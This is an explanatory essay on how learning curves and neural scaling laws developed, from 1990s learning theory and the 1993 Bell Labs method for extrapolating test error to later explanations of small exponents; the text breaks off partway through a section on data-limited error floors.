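# Early learning-curve research and the credit for discovering neural scaling laws

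## Learning curves, power laws and exponents

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a neural network's error as a function of the amount of training data, the model size or the computation used in training. Researchers at Bell Labs fitted such formulas to neural networks in 1993 and used them to predict error on larger training sets. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured them across four fields at the Chinese company Baidu. Yet people usually credit the discovery to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a paper OpenAI published that January. What was new in 2020, and why does that paper get the credit?

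The formulas are useful because large training runs are expensive, and a laboratory can use a handful of small runs to forecast roughly what a large one will achieve before paying for it. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, ranks scaling laws among the most important empirical findings in deep learning. Textbooks have begun to teach their discovery as a single event. Manning's *Expanding the boundaries of learning*, a book chapter about the 2020 paper, presents it as "the discovery that prediction error declines according to power-law relationships". The older and newer papers did not all plot the same quantities, so a fair comparison has to start with what is on their axes.

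### What a learning curve plots

A learning curve plots a model's error on unseen data against the number of training examples. To draw one, a researcher sets some data aside for testing, trains separate models from scratch on, for example, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples, and measures each model's error on the same test data. A lucky or unlucky draw of training examples can put a point far from the trend, which is why Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define the curve as an average over many training sets of each size.

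The curve of a single training run follows one model on one training set as the number of training steps grows. Viering and Loog call it a training curve, but many researchers also call it a learning curve, as Frank Rosenblatt did in his 1958 paper on the perceptron, an early neural network, and Kaplan and colleagues did in 2020. A training curve helps someone decide when to stop a run, but deciding whether to pay for another million labelled examples requires a curve of performance against training-set size. From here on, "learning curve" refers only to that second kind.

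The vertical axis can show either error or loss. Error, in the narrow sense, is the share of answers the model gets wrong. Loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and for a language model it measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The usual measure, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a long text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39. With the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens that Kaplan and colleagues used, a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8. Error rates and losses have different ranges, so their rates of improvement can't be compared directly.

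### The power law and its exponent

The formula that recurs throughout this literature is:

error = floor + constant × n^(−exponent)

Here n is the number of training examples. The floor is the error that remains however much data the researcher adds; papers also call it the asymptotic or irreducible error. The constant sets the height of the curve and the exponent its steepness. A larger exponent means faster improvement. (Hestness and colleagues print their exponents with a minus sign; here they are always positive.)

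The part of the formula after the floor is a power law: a quantity proportional to n raised to a fixed negative power. Subtracting the floor from both sides and taking logarithms gives:

log(error − floor) = log(constant) − exponent × log(n)

This is the equation of a straight line with a slope of minus the exponent. The error above the floor therefore falls along a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, where each doubling takes up the same distance. Every doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the error above the floor.

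If the error floor is zero, halving the error takes 2^(1/exponent) times as much data. That is 4 times as much for an exponent of 0.5 and about 20,000 times as much for an exponent of 0.07. At the lower exponent, a team with a million examples would need about 20 billion.

| Exponent | Error left after doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 71% | 4 times |
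| 0.35 | 78% | about 7 times |
| 0.2 | 87% | 32 times |
| 0.1 | 93% | about 1,000 times |
| 0.07 | 95% | about 20,000 times |

The bottom row is realistic. Hestness and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.0656 for language models that predict whole words, which gives a multiplier of about 39,000.

The constant drops out of this calculation. A better network design that cuts the constant by 10% lowers the error by 10% at every data size, without changing the exponent. When the exponent is small, matching that improvement with the old design can require much more data. A 10% lower error takes about 1.2 times the data at an exponent of 0.5 and 4.5 times at 0.07.

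### How a floor bends the line

Real tasks rarely allow an error of zero. Some photographs are too blurred for anyone to identify, some test labels are wrong, and most sentences could continue in more than one way. If the researcher plots the error without subtracting the lowest achievable error, the line starts out fairly straight and then levels off.

A curve with a floor of 5%, a constant of 1 and an exponent of 0.5 gives an error of 15% with 100 examples, 10% with 400, 7.5% with 1,600 and 6% with 10,000. A researcher who has only the first two measurements and draws a straight line through them on logarithmic axes will get an exponent of 0.29. Extended to 10,000 examples, that line gives an error of 3.9%, which is impossible because the floor is 5%.

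The slope at any point equals the true exponent times the share of the error above the floor. At 10,000 examples, only one of the six percentage points of error is above the floor, so the curve looks as if its exponent were about 0.08. On its own, a shallow slope could mean either slow learning, in which case more data will keep helping a little for a long time, or fast learning that has nearly reached the floor, in which case more data is close to useless.

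Fitting the floor along with the constant and the exponent removes the bias, but three unknowns need more evidence than two, and over a short range different combinations fit equally well. The same two measurements, 15% and 10%, lie exactly on a curve with no floor and an exponent of 0.29, on one with a floor of 5% and an exponent of 0.5, and on one with a floor of 8% and an exponent of 0.9. For 10,000 examples, these curves predict 3.9%, 6% and 8.1%. For 1,600 examples they predict 6.7%, 7.5% and 8.6%, so a third run of that size would help, but only if chance moves the result by less than about half a point.

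This is the basic difficulty of extrapolation, which uses a curve fitted to small runs to predict the result of a larger one. Viering and Loog advise researchers to hold back some measured points and test the fitted curve on them, as they would test a model on unseen data. Points at the small end of the curve can also mislead, because a network trained on too few examples does little better than guessing, and its results do not follow the power law.

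Not every learning curve follows a power law. The main alternative is the exponential, in which a fixed number of extra examples, rather than a doubling, removes a fixed fraction of the error above the floor. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) gives a simple model of when to expect each. Suppose a learner masters any situation the first time it occurs, so that its error is the chance that the next situation is new. If all situations are equally common, the error falls exponentially. If a few are common and many are rare, with frequency falling as a power of rank, the error follows a power law, because each doubling of experience adds only the next, rarer group of situations.

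The evidence from real datasets is mixed. Viering and Loog report that studies often find a good fit for the power law with a floor. But in one study they review, of a decision-tree program on 121 datasets, the exponential with a floor fit best in 64 cases and the power law with a floor in 13. That study compared the formulas only on points already measured, so it is weak evidence about which extrapolates better. Viering and Loog consider the power law no more than a good candidate.

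### Data, parameters and training compute

Data is one of three things that a developer can increase. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and their count is the model's size. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the training run takes. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it from the other two. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and the step that works out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many again. That makes six:

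training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

A model with a billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

There are three possible laws, one for each quantity, and a researcher who has one cannot simply derive the others from it. One obstacle is that a quantity held fixed can become a bottleneck. If the model stays the same size while the data grows, the error falls for a while and then levels off, because the model lacks the capacity to use what the extra examples contain. This floor comes from the model rather than the task, so a bigger model would have a lower one. Researchers cannot tell how much lower from the small model's learning curve. They need a different experiment, with many model sizes and plenty of data for each. Kaplan and colleagues therefore say that each of their laws holds only while the other two quantities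 are not the limiting factor.

Laboratories pay for compute, and the same compute budget can train a small model on a lot of data or a large model on less. Suppose that loss falls as data^(−0.1) as long as the model is big enough. If the parameters must grow in proportion to the data to keep the model big enough, compute grows as the square of the data, and the exponent for compute is 0.05. If the parameters need to grow only as the square root of the data, the exponent for compute is about 0.067. The law for data doesn't determine which case holds, so someone who had measured error only against data would still have had no law for compute.

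### Older learning curves in psychology and industry

Psychologists and engineers drew learning curves long before machine learning existed. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus recorded how many repetitions it takes to memorise lists of meaningless syllables, and in the 1890s William Bryan and Noble Harter tracked telegraph operators as they learned the code. In *Learning by Chunking*, Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) trace the power law in psychology to a 1926 study by Snoddy. They write the law as T = B × N^(−α), where T is the time a task takes and N is the number of times the person has done it, and they take logarithms to show why it plots as a straight line on log-log axes. In one of their examples, people pressed the buttons that matched a pattern of ten lights, and their response times followed a power law over more than 75,000 trials.

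In industry the curve goes back to T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright aircraft company, who found in 1936 that the labour needed per aeroplane fell by a constant fraction each time the total number built doubled. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* fits the same formula to wartime production of the B-17 bomber at Boeing's Seattle plant, where the average aircraft took 142,837 hours of direct labour in September 1941 and 15,316 in August 1944. The fitted exponent is 0.472, which means that labour per aircraft fell by 27.9% with each doubling of the total built. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) notes that managers and governments have also used the power law to forecast how far costs will drop.

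Novikov sees all this work as one tradition and writes that an engineer planning a large language model is using "Wright's curve, with tokens in place of aircraft". The formula is the same, but a machine-learning curve measures performance on examples the model was not trained on. Ebbinghaus, who experimented on himself, recited the same syllables he had studied, and Boeing's workers built the same bomber repeatedly, so Viering and Loog compare these curves to performance on the training set. The factory data are also harder to interpret, because Boeing's rate of production rose along with the total number of aircraft built. Mishina warns that statistics alone can hardly separate the effect of experience from that of larger scale. A machine-learning researcher, by contrast, chooses the size of the training set and can repeat the run.

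The main works on such curves for learning machines, in order of date, are:

- **1988 to 1996:** theoretical work on how fast error should fall with data, by David Haussler, Shun-ichi Amari, Sebastian Seung and others
- **1993:** *Learning Curves: Asymptotic Values and Rate of Convergence*, by Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs
- **2001:** Michele Banko and Eric Brill's experiments with a billion words of text
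- **2016 and 2017:** large-data studies of speech recognition by Amodei and colleagues and of image recognition by Sun and colleagues
- **2017:** the Baidu study by Hestness and colleagues
- **2019:** *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, by Rosenfeld and colleagues
- **2020:** the OpenAI paper by Kaplan and colleagues
- **2022:** DeepMind's Chinchilla study of how to divide compute between model size and data

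## What theorists predicted between 1988 and 1996

Theorists worked out the shape of learning curves decades before anyone trained a large language model. Some, mostly computer scientists, asked how large a learner's error could be after n examples, whatever the data looked like. Others, mostly physicists, calculated the average error of particular networks on particular kinds of data. Both groups derived power laws, but with much larger exponents than researchers later measured in large networks.

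### Worst-case bounds

In the simplest version of the problem, an unknown rule labels each example yes or no. The learner has a fixed list of candidate rules and picks one that agrees with every example so far. *Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Haussler, 1988) put a limit on how wrong the chosen rule could still be.

A rule with a true error of e gives the wrong answer in a fraction e of all cases. It gets one random example right with probability 1 − e, and n in a row with probability (1 − e)^n, which is close to exp(−en) when e is small. A rule with an error of 1% has a 37% chance of getting 100 examples in a row right, but only about 1 chance in 23,000 of getting 1,000 in a row right.

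With a long list of candidates, one of the bad rules might survive by luck. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If there are M candidates, the chance that any rule with an error above e survives is therefore at most M × exp(−en). Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives:

e = (ln M + ln 20) / n

For 2^20 candidates, about a million, ln M is 13.9 and ln 20 is 3.0. With 10,000 examples, the learner can be 95% confident that any rule that fits them all has a true error below 16.9/10,000, or about 0.17%. Doubling the number of examples halves this bound, so the exponent is 1. The length of the list matters much less, because only its logarithm enters the formula. A list a million times longer would raise the bound to 0.31%.

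A neural network with continuous weights can represent infinitely many rules, which makes ln M useless. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues replaced ln M with a measure that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had introduced. A class of rules "shatters" a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points yes or no, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter.

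Suppose each rule labels points on a line positive inside some interval and negative outside it. Intervals can produce all four labellings of two points. With three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. For rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides, it is 4. Shattering d points takes 2^d different rules, so a finite list of M rules has a dimension of at most log₂ M. The million rules above therefore have a dimension of at most 20. Blumer and colleagues proved that a learner can guarantee a low error for every possible distribution of the data only if the VC dimension is finite. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, had already used the dimension to measure a learner's bias. A learner with a lower dimension has a stronger bias and needs fewer examples.

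A guarantee this general requires many examples. Blumer and colleagues give the example of learning what counts as a "medium build" for a man, which they define as a weight of 150 to 185 pounds and a height of 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet. The learner draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. For an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, it needs about 1,750 examples according to their argument about this particular learner, but about 33,000 according to their general formula, with a VC dimension of 4.

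### Why noise slows learning

If some labels are wrong at random, even the best rule makes mistakes, so the learner can no longer discard a rule the first time it fails. It has to compare how often the rules fail, and chance affects those counts. Suppose the best rule has an error of 5%. Its measured error has a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points on 10,000 examples and 0.11 points on 40,000. Rules whose true errors differ by less than the standard deviation are hard to tell apart. Quadrupling the data only halves the detectable difference, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5.

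Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1996), in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, derive a bound that covers both cases:

error ≤ floor + 2 × √(floor × L / n) + L / n

At 95% confidence, L is ln M + ln 20, and the floor is the error of the best rule on the list. If the floor is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier one. With a floor of 5% and the same million rules and 10,000 examples, the bound is 7.0%, two points above the floor. With 40,000 examples, it is about one point above.

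The last term dominates when n is small and the square-root term dominates when n is large, so the bound falls steeply at first and then more slowly. The two terms are equal when n = L/(4 × floor), which is 84 examples for a floor of 5% and about 4,200 for a floor of 0.1%. A researcher who measured only the early part of such a curve would overestimate how much more data would help.

Nobody can improve much on these rates without assuming something about the data, because for every class of rules some distribution of inputs is nearly as hard as the bound allows. Real data can be easier. Haussler and colleagues cite Martin and Pittman's experiments on handwritten characters, in which networks sometimes reached a low error with far fewer examples than they had weights. The VC dimension of a network is roughly its number of weights, and the bounds guarantee nothing when there are fewer examples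 than that.

### Average curves from statistical physics

Physicists can predict how a material behaves from averages over its huge number of atoms, without following each one. In the late 1980s, some of them began to treat the weights of a neural network the same way. They let the number of weights and the number of examples grow together at a fixed ratio, and calculated the average error at each ratio. This method requires assumptions about the inputs that a worst-case bound does not, but it estimates the learning curve itself rather than an upper limit on it.

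Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, found that the error of a learning machine that makes yes-or-no decisions can approach its final value in four ways:

| Training labels | Machine | Error after n examples | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | Deterministic, with a single correct setting of its parameters | a / n | 1 |
| No noise | Deterministic, with a whole region of correct settings | a / n² | 2 |
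| Noisy | Deterministic | a / √n | 0.5 |
| Noisy | Stochastic | c + a / n | 1, above a floor of c |

Noise lowers the exponent to 0.5 for a deterministic machine, which always gives the same answer to the same input. For a stochastic machine, which gives each answer with some probability, the exponent is 1 and the noise shows up as an error floor. Amari and colleagues derived these results with a shortcut from physics called the annealed approximation, which averages the number of surviving rules over all possible training sets. A few unusual training sets can inflate that average.

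In *A universal theorem on learning curves*, Amari also proved a more general result for machines that learn yes-or-no labels without noise. The average uncertainty about the next label falls as d/n, where d is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of training examples. The machine's design affects this result only through d.

Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, showed that the error of a network with continuously varying weights and smooth responses eventually follows a power law. If the weights can take only a few separate values, the error can instead drop suddenly from a high value to zero. The same three physicists had reported such drops in *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, where computer simulations agreed with the calculations when training was very noisy.

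### Sudden drops and unusual exponents

Haussler and colleagues explained the drops by counting the candidate rules at each level of true error and multiplying each count by (1 − e)^n, the probability that a rule with error e survives n examples. The learner's error can be no higher than the highest level at which some rules are still expected to survive. The earlier bound treats every bad rule as if it had the smallest error that counts as bad, whereas this method uses each rule's actual error.

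One of their examples is a perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights, in which every weight is either +1 or −1. Suppose it has 10,000 weights. A rule with one wrong weight has an error of about 0.64%, and there are 10,000 such rules. After 14,500 examples, each of these rules has about a 10^−40 chance of still fitting every example, so none is likely to be left. A rule with about 15% of its weights wrong has an error of about 26% and is far less likely to fit every example. But there are more than 10^1,800 such rules, so some remain after all the nearly correct ones are gone. Once further examples rule these out too, only the correct rule remains, and the bound falls from about 26% straight to zero.

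That happens at 1.448 examples per weight. A less rigorous method from physics puts the actual drop at 1.245, and exhaustive computer searches with up to 32 weights are consistent with that figure. The simple bound based on the length of the list guarantees a perfect result only after about 1.1 million examples, some 75 times as many.

The curve can also depend on which rule is correct. Suppose each example has a million random yes-or-no attributes, and a rule is a list of attributes that must all be present. If the correct rule has no requirements, every example is positive and rules out the attributes it lacks as requirements. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining attributes, so about 20 examples are enough. If the correct rule is that no example is positive, the error declines slowly, roughly as a power law. Both cases have the same candidate rules and inputs, so a worst-case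 bound gives them the same curve.

Haussler and colleagues also found exponents other than 0.5 and 1. For the perceptron with ±1 weights and noisy inputs, they derived four bounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the exponents are 0.5, 2/3, 1 and 2, from the crudest bound to the sharpest. A theorist who relied on the crudest bound could therefore underestimate the exponent by a factor of four.

The sudden drops disappeared in a version where the perceptron could not represent the correct rule exactly and the error floor was above about 1.2%. Most real tasks have a higher floor, and most real networks have continuous weights. Haussler and colleagues knew of few natural examples with infinitely many rules where the curve was not a power law. They called their theory "descriptive rather than prescriptive" because using it requires knowing the distribution of the inputs, which practitioners seldom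 know.

### Why the predicted exponents were too large

The theorists were right about the form of the curve, and the Bell Labs researchers could rely on it in 1993 when they extrapolated from small training sets. But most of the exponents the theorists predicted were between 0.5 and 2, higher than the values of about 0.07 to 0.35 that the Baidu study measured in 2017. A thousand times as much data reduces the error above the floor to about 3% of its former value if the exponent is 0.5, but only to about 62% if it is 0.07.

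Loose bounds can't explain this gap. A loose bound should make learning look slower than it is, but the measured learning was slower than the bound guaranteed. If a learner chooses from a fixed, finite list of rules and picks the one with the fewest training mistakes, its error must eventually approach that of the best rule on the list at least as fast as 1/√n. An exponent of 0.07 can't last forever under those conditions. Either the measurements had not reached the range where the guarantee applies, or large networks and real data don't meet its conditions.

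Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, argues that the conditions were wrong. In a model with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data, the error in each estimated parameter shrinks as 1/√n. The loss then has an exponent of 0.5 if it is proportional to that error, or 1 if it is proportional to the error's square, as cross-entropy is near its minimum. Other values do not normally arise, so Hutter conjectures that smaller exponents require data of unbounded complexity, in which there is always something left to learn.

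His own model has the same kind of learner as Novikov's, one that is wrong only when the next item is new. There are infinitely many items, each with a fixed label for the learner to memorise. If item i has frequency f(i), the expected error after n examples is the sum over all items of:

f(i) × (1 − f(i))^n

The second factor is the probability that item i has not yet come up, and the first is the probability that it comes up next. Suppose the frequencies have a heavy tail, so that a large share of all occurrences belongs to rare items. Specifically, let the frequency of the item at rank i be proportional to i^−(1 + α), a pattern known as Zipf's law. After n examples, the learner has probably met the items with frequencies above 1/n and missed most of the rest. The boundary lies at a rank of about n^(1/(1 + α)). The items beyond rank r have a combined frequency of about r^−α. Putting the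 boundary rank into this expression gives the learning curve:

error ∝ n^−β, where β = α / (1 + α)

The exponent can take any value between 0 and 1, depending on how heavy the tail is. With α = 1 it is 0.5. With α = 0.1 it is 0.091, so halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data. An exponent of 0.07 corresponds to an α of about 0.075, which is plausible for language because a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank (an α near zero). Error also follows a power law when frequencies fall off exponentially with rank, but the exponent is then 1, so the small exponent is better evidence of a heavy tail than the power law itself.

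Hutter tested the idea on word frequencies from a book in the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection of files for testing data compression. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well over a moderate range. With more data, the error fell faster than the power law because a book contains a finite number of words and the learner eventually runs out of new ones.

With noisy labels, the loss in Hutter's model has three parts: a floor, a term for the error in estimating parameters, which shrinks as 1/√n or 1/n, and the term n^−β for items not yet seen. The theorists of the 1990s had calculated the second term correctly. When β is small, the third term shrinks so slowly that it makes the second hard to detect.

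The model is weak because its learner never generalises. Seeing "cat" a thousand times does not help it with "cats". Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning and does not know whether the formula for β holds outside it. The model also leaves out the number of parameters, so it cannot explain how error changes with it.

### Explanations that allow for generalisation

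In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) start from a learner that generalises by treating similar inputs alike. Its error on a new input depends on how far away the nearest training example is. If the inputs vary in d independent ways, halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples, so the exponent is proportional to 1/d. Bahri and colleagues expect an exponent of at least about 4/d for networks that approximate a smooth function well, so data with d = 40 could have an exponent of 0.1. These exponents apply when the network is very large compared with the dataset. When the data far outnumber the parameters, they find that the loss approaches its limit with an exponent of 1 whatever the architecture, which matches one of the rates from the 1990s.

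Their experiments support the dimension formula on artificial data, where they could set d themselves. The relationship was less clear on standard image datasets. They also found that changing the input images strongly affected the exponent, while merging the labels into broader categories did not. This suggests that the exponent depends mainly on the inputs, but either dimension or rarity could still be the cause, because Hutter's exponent depends only on how often each input occurs.

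In *Implicit Bias Produces Neural Scaling Laws in Learning Curves*, D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025) studied how the perceptron's error changes during training. The overall size of its weights, called the norm, grows as it trains. They measured the perceptron's error relative to that of a simple older learning rule. This relative error first falls as the norm to the power −0.5, and the norm at which it is lowest grows in proportion to the amount of data, n. The lowest relative error therefore falls as 1/√n. The older rule's error also falls as 1/√n, so the perceptron's actual error falls as 1/n, as Amari and colleagues had found for noiseless labels and a single correct setting.

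D'Amico and colleagues found the same pair of laws in three kinds of image-recognition network, including vision transformers, on three standard datasets. The result connects the course of a single training run to the learning curve, which the older theory did not. But the laws disappeared when they trained the perceptron with squared error instead of the logistic loss, a form of cross-entropy. They had to measure the exponents for the deep networks because the theory does not yet predict them.

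## The Bell Labs method for predicting test error, 1993

In the early 1990s, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories in Holmdel, New Jersey, were training neural networks to read handwritten digits. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues recount in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that the group started with 1,200 digits from twelve writers and moved on to 7,064 training digits from handwritten ZIP codes. By 1993 it had 60,000. Training one network on all of them took three weeks, so training ten candidate designs on one computer would have taken seven months.

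In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues proposed training each candidate network on a small part of the data and extrapolating its learning curve to the full set. The laboratory would then spend three weeks on full training only for a network with a good forecast. They presented the method at the 1993 Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) conference in Denver, though many citations, including some of their own, date it to 1994. Two of the five authors had worked on the theory of learning curves. Vladimir Vapnik had co-invented the VC dimension, and Sara Solla had written with the physicist Naftali Tishby about learning in layered networks.

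### Why a small trial can pick the wrong network

Training every candidate on 10,000 images and keeping the one with the lowest test error works as a shortcut only if the ranking is the same at 60,000. Cortes and colleagues sketch an example with three classifiers, in which the best one at 10,000 examples loses its lead above 15,000. A small network may learn quickly but level off at a high error, so a larger network that starts out worse can end up better.

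Later comparisons found that learning curves often cross. Viering and Loog describe a study that compared decision trees with logistic regression, a simpler linear method, on 36 datasets. The curves crossed on 15 of them, with the trees performing better on the larger training sets. In another study, the curves of two simple classifiers crossed on 7 of 15 datasets.

### How training error helps

Because test errors alone leave the floor uncertain over a short range, Cortes and colleagues got more information out of each run by also using the training error, the share of its own training examples that the network gets wrong. Their model for large training sets is:

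test error = a + b / l^α

training error = a − b / l^α

Here l is the number of training examples, a is the error floor, b is the constant and α is the exponent. As l grows, the test error falls towards the floor and the training error rises towards it.

The training error starts low because a network can fit a few examples almost perfectly, including their quirks. New examples have different quirks, so the same fitting raises the test error. In one very simple case, fitting lowers the training error exactly as much as it raises the test error. Suppose someone predicts the next in a series of noisy measurements by averaging the n so far, and the noise has a variance of 1. The average lies a little closer to those n measurements than the true value does. Its expected squared error is 1 − 1/n on those measurements and 1 + 1/n on a new one, or 0.9 and 1.1 when n is ten.

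Cortes worked out the gap for other simple learning machines in a doctoral thesis, *Prediction of generalization ability in learning machines* (1993). For networks with many weights, the Bell Labs group relied on work in statistical physics by Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, which supports a symmetrical power law with an exponent between 0.5 and 1.

Adding the two equations cancels the power law, and subtracting one from the other cancels the floor:

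test error + training error = 2a

test error − training error = 2b / l^α

The sum should therefore be the same at every training-set size, and half of it is the floor. The difference should fall along a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the line's slope gives α and its height gives b.

### The procedure

The method has four steps:

1. Measure the test and training errors at several intermediate training-set sizes.
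2. Plot the logarithms of their sum and their difference against the logarithm of the size.
3. Fit a straight line to each and read off a, b and α.
4. Use the two formulas to extrapolate both errors to the full dataset.

The top two rows of this table are invented measurements, and the bottom row is the forecast that follows from them:

| Examples | Test error | Training error | Sum | Difference |
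|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 20,000 | 4.4% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| 60,000 (forecast) | 3.8% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 1.6% |

The sum is 6.0% both times, so the floor is 3%. Doubling the data multiplies the difference by 0.7, which gives an exponent of about 0.51. Going from 10,000 to 60,000 examples multiplies the difference by 6^(−0.51), or about 0.4, which leaves 1.6 points. Adding half of that to the floor gives a forecast test error of 3.8%.

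Without the training errors, the two test errors would fit any floor from zero to just under 4.4%, so the forecast for 60,000 examples could be anything from 3.6% to 4.4%. The uncertainty grows with the number of examples. For a million examples, a curve with no floor gives 2.1%, whereas the Bell Labs method gives 3.2%.

Even unlimited data would reduce this network's error only from 3.8% to the 3% floor, so a designer who needs 2% would have to change the network.

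### When the method fails

The test and training errors may approach the floor along curves of the same shape but with different constants. Their sum then drifts as the training set grows, a sign that something is wrong. Suppose the floor is 3%, and the test and training errors are 5.0% and 2.0% with 10,000 examples and 4.0% and 2.5% with 40,000. The sum falls from 7.0% to 6.5%, and half of it overestimates the floor both times. Cortes and colleagues' remedy uses the difference between the errors, which still follows a straight line whose height gives the total of the two constants. The researcher then looks for the split of that total that makes a weighted sum of the errors the same at every training-set size. Here, one third of the test error plus two thirds of the training error is 3.0% at both sizes, the correct floor.

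The method works only once the network has too much data to memorise. Cortes, Jackel and Chiang explain in *Limits on Learning Machine Accuracy Imposed by Data Quality* that below some critical amount of data, a network has enough free parameters to fit every training example, which makes its training error zero. If its test error is 8%, averaging the two errors gives 4%, but this average can't be used to estimate the floor.

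The training and test examples must also come from the same source, or the two errors will not converge. The digits came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Paid census employees wrote the training digits, and uncooperative high-school students wrote the test digits. Entrants in a NIST competition had error rates below 1% on images held back from the training set, but did much worse on the test set. The Bell Labs researchers therefore mixed the two sources to make what LeCun and colleagues call Modified NIST, or MNIST.

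### The experiments

Cortes and colleagues started with linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and answer yes or no depending on the total. The task was to separate images of the digits 0 to 4 from those of 5 to 9, using 256 input values. No setting of the weights gets every image right, so the error can't fall to zero. At each training-set size, they trained a classifier on ten different samples and averaged the errors. They extrapolated the curves from training sets of up to 2,560 examples to 15,360, six times as many. They called the prediction excellent, but pointed out that linear classifiers are too weak for many practical tasks.

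Cortes and colleagues also trained a fully connected network with 100 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs to recognise digits, using 20 different training sets of each size. The sum and the difference again followed straight lines from intermediate training-set sizes onwards. This supported the formulas for a network with a hidden layer, but they did not report a forecast for it.

The most realistic test used LeNet, the group's convolutional network. A convolutional network applies the same small sets of weights at every position in an image, and each set produces a "feature map" of where a particular pattern occurs. The researchers had designed a new version with more feature maps. They could already tell from training on 12,000 images that it would beat the old version on the full dataset, but they wanted to know by how much, and whether the improvement was worth three weeks of computing.

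Using three data points from the new network, the researchers predicted that its test error at 60,000 images would be less than half the old network's. They went ahead with the full run, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

This forecast is good evidence that the method was useful, because the researchers had a real decision to make and checked the forecast against a run they had not used to fit the curve. It is much weaker evidence for a general law. They made only one such forecast, for one convolutional network, by fitting a curve to three points and extending it by a factor of about five. They showed the agreement on a graph but gave no margin of error. Every experiment in the paper with a stated task used handwritten digits.

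In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) fitted a power law with a floor to the test errors of modern image classifiers. For 16 classifiers on a standard set of small photographs, they used runs with 25 to 200 images per class to predict the error with 400, and typically missed by 0.85 percentage points. For one network, they also simulated the effect of chance by redrawing four measurements 100 times and refitting the curve each time. The estimates of the error and the slope at the largest measured size were stable, but the estimated floor varied widely. A few points can therefore support a short-range forecast of the curve without establishing its floor. The Bell Labs method avoids some of this uncertainty by taking the floor from the training error, provided the training and test errors are symmetrical.

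LeCun and colleagues confirm that learning curves, which plot training and test error at different data sizes, helped guide the laboratory's search for better networks. The curves showed that the networks needed more capacity, meaning roughly more free parameters, and the search led to LeNet 4 and LeNet 5.

### Harder tasks and smaller exponents

Cortes and colleagues also compared the exponent with the error floor for three tasks and found that tasks with a higher floor had a smaller exponent. No theory of the time explained this pattern. They could adjust the floor with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits how closely the classifier can match the correct rule.

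The exponents were between about 0.6 and 0.9. Ten times as much data reduces the error above the floor to 13% of its previous value if the exponent is 0.9, but only to 25% if it is 0.6. A hard task therefore has a higher floor and also needs more data to approach it.

Cortes and colleagues found high floors with small exponents. A common fitting mistake, setting the floor too high when fitting test errors alone, would instead make the exponent too large. The researchers suspected that their result came from using only 256 inputs, because the theory assumed very large networks. Results from classifiers with more or fewer inputs were consistent with that explanation.

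The bound that Haussler and colleagues published in 1996 suggests another possible cause. Its 1/√n term grows with the floor but its 1/n term does not, so a higher floor moves the overall exponent from 1 towards 0.5. When the 1/n term equals 1%, the exponent is 1 with no floor, 0.81 with a floor of 0.1% and 0.57 with a floor of 10%. If the same happens in real learning curves, the Bell Labs group was measuring a gradual change between two known rates. But the bound is only an upper limit on the error, and a real curve can have a different slope.

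Viering and Loog list the 1993 paper among three that found evidence of a link between a learning curve's floor and its exponent. They call most findings of this kind preliminary.

All these exponents were much larger than those the Baidu researchers later measured. The classifiers' small size may partly explain this. A linear classifier with 256 inputs has about 256 weights, so even 2,560 examples give ten per weight, which is close to the conditions the theories of the time assumed.

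### Finding the limit set by the data

The error floor in the 1993 method is specific to one network. A linear classifier's error may level off at 15% on images that a better network classifies almost perfectly. Cortes, Jackel and Chiang wanted to know how much of the error no network could remove because it came from the data itself.

They estimated the floor of a small network by averaging its training and test errors, then repeated this with larger and larger networks. The floor should fall at first, because a larger network can represent more complicated rules. It stops falling once the network is flexible enough that only the noise in the data is left.

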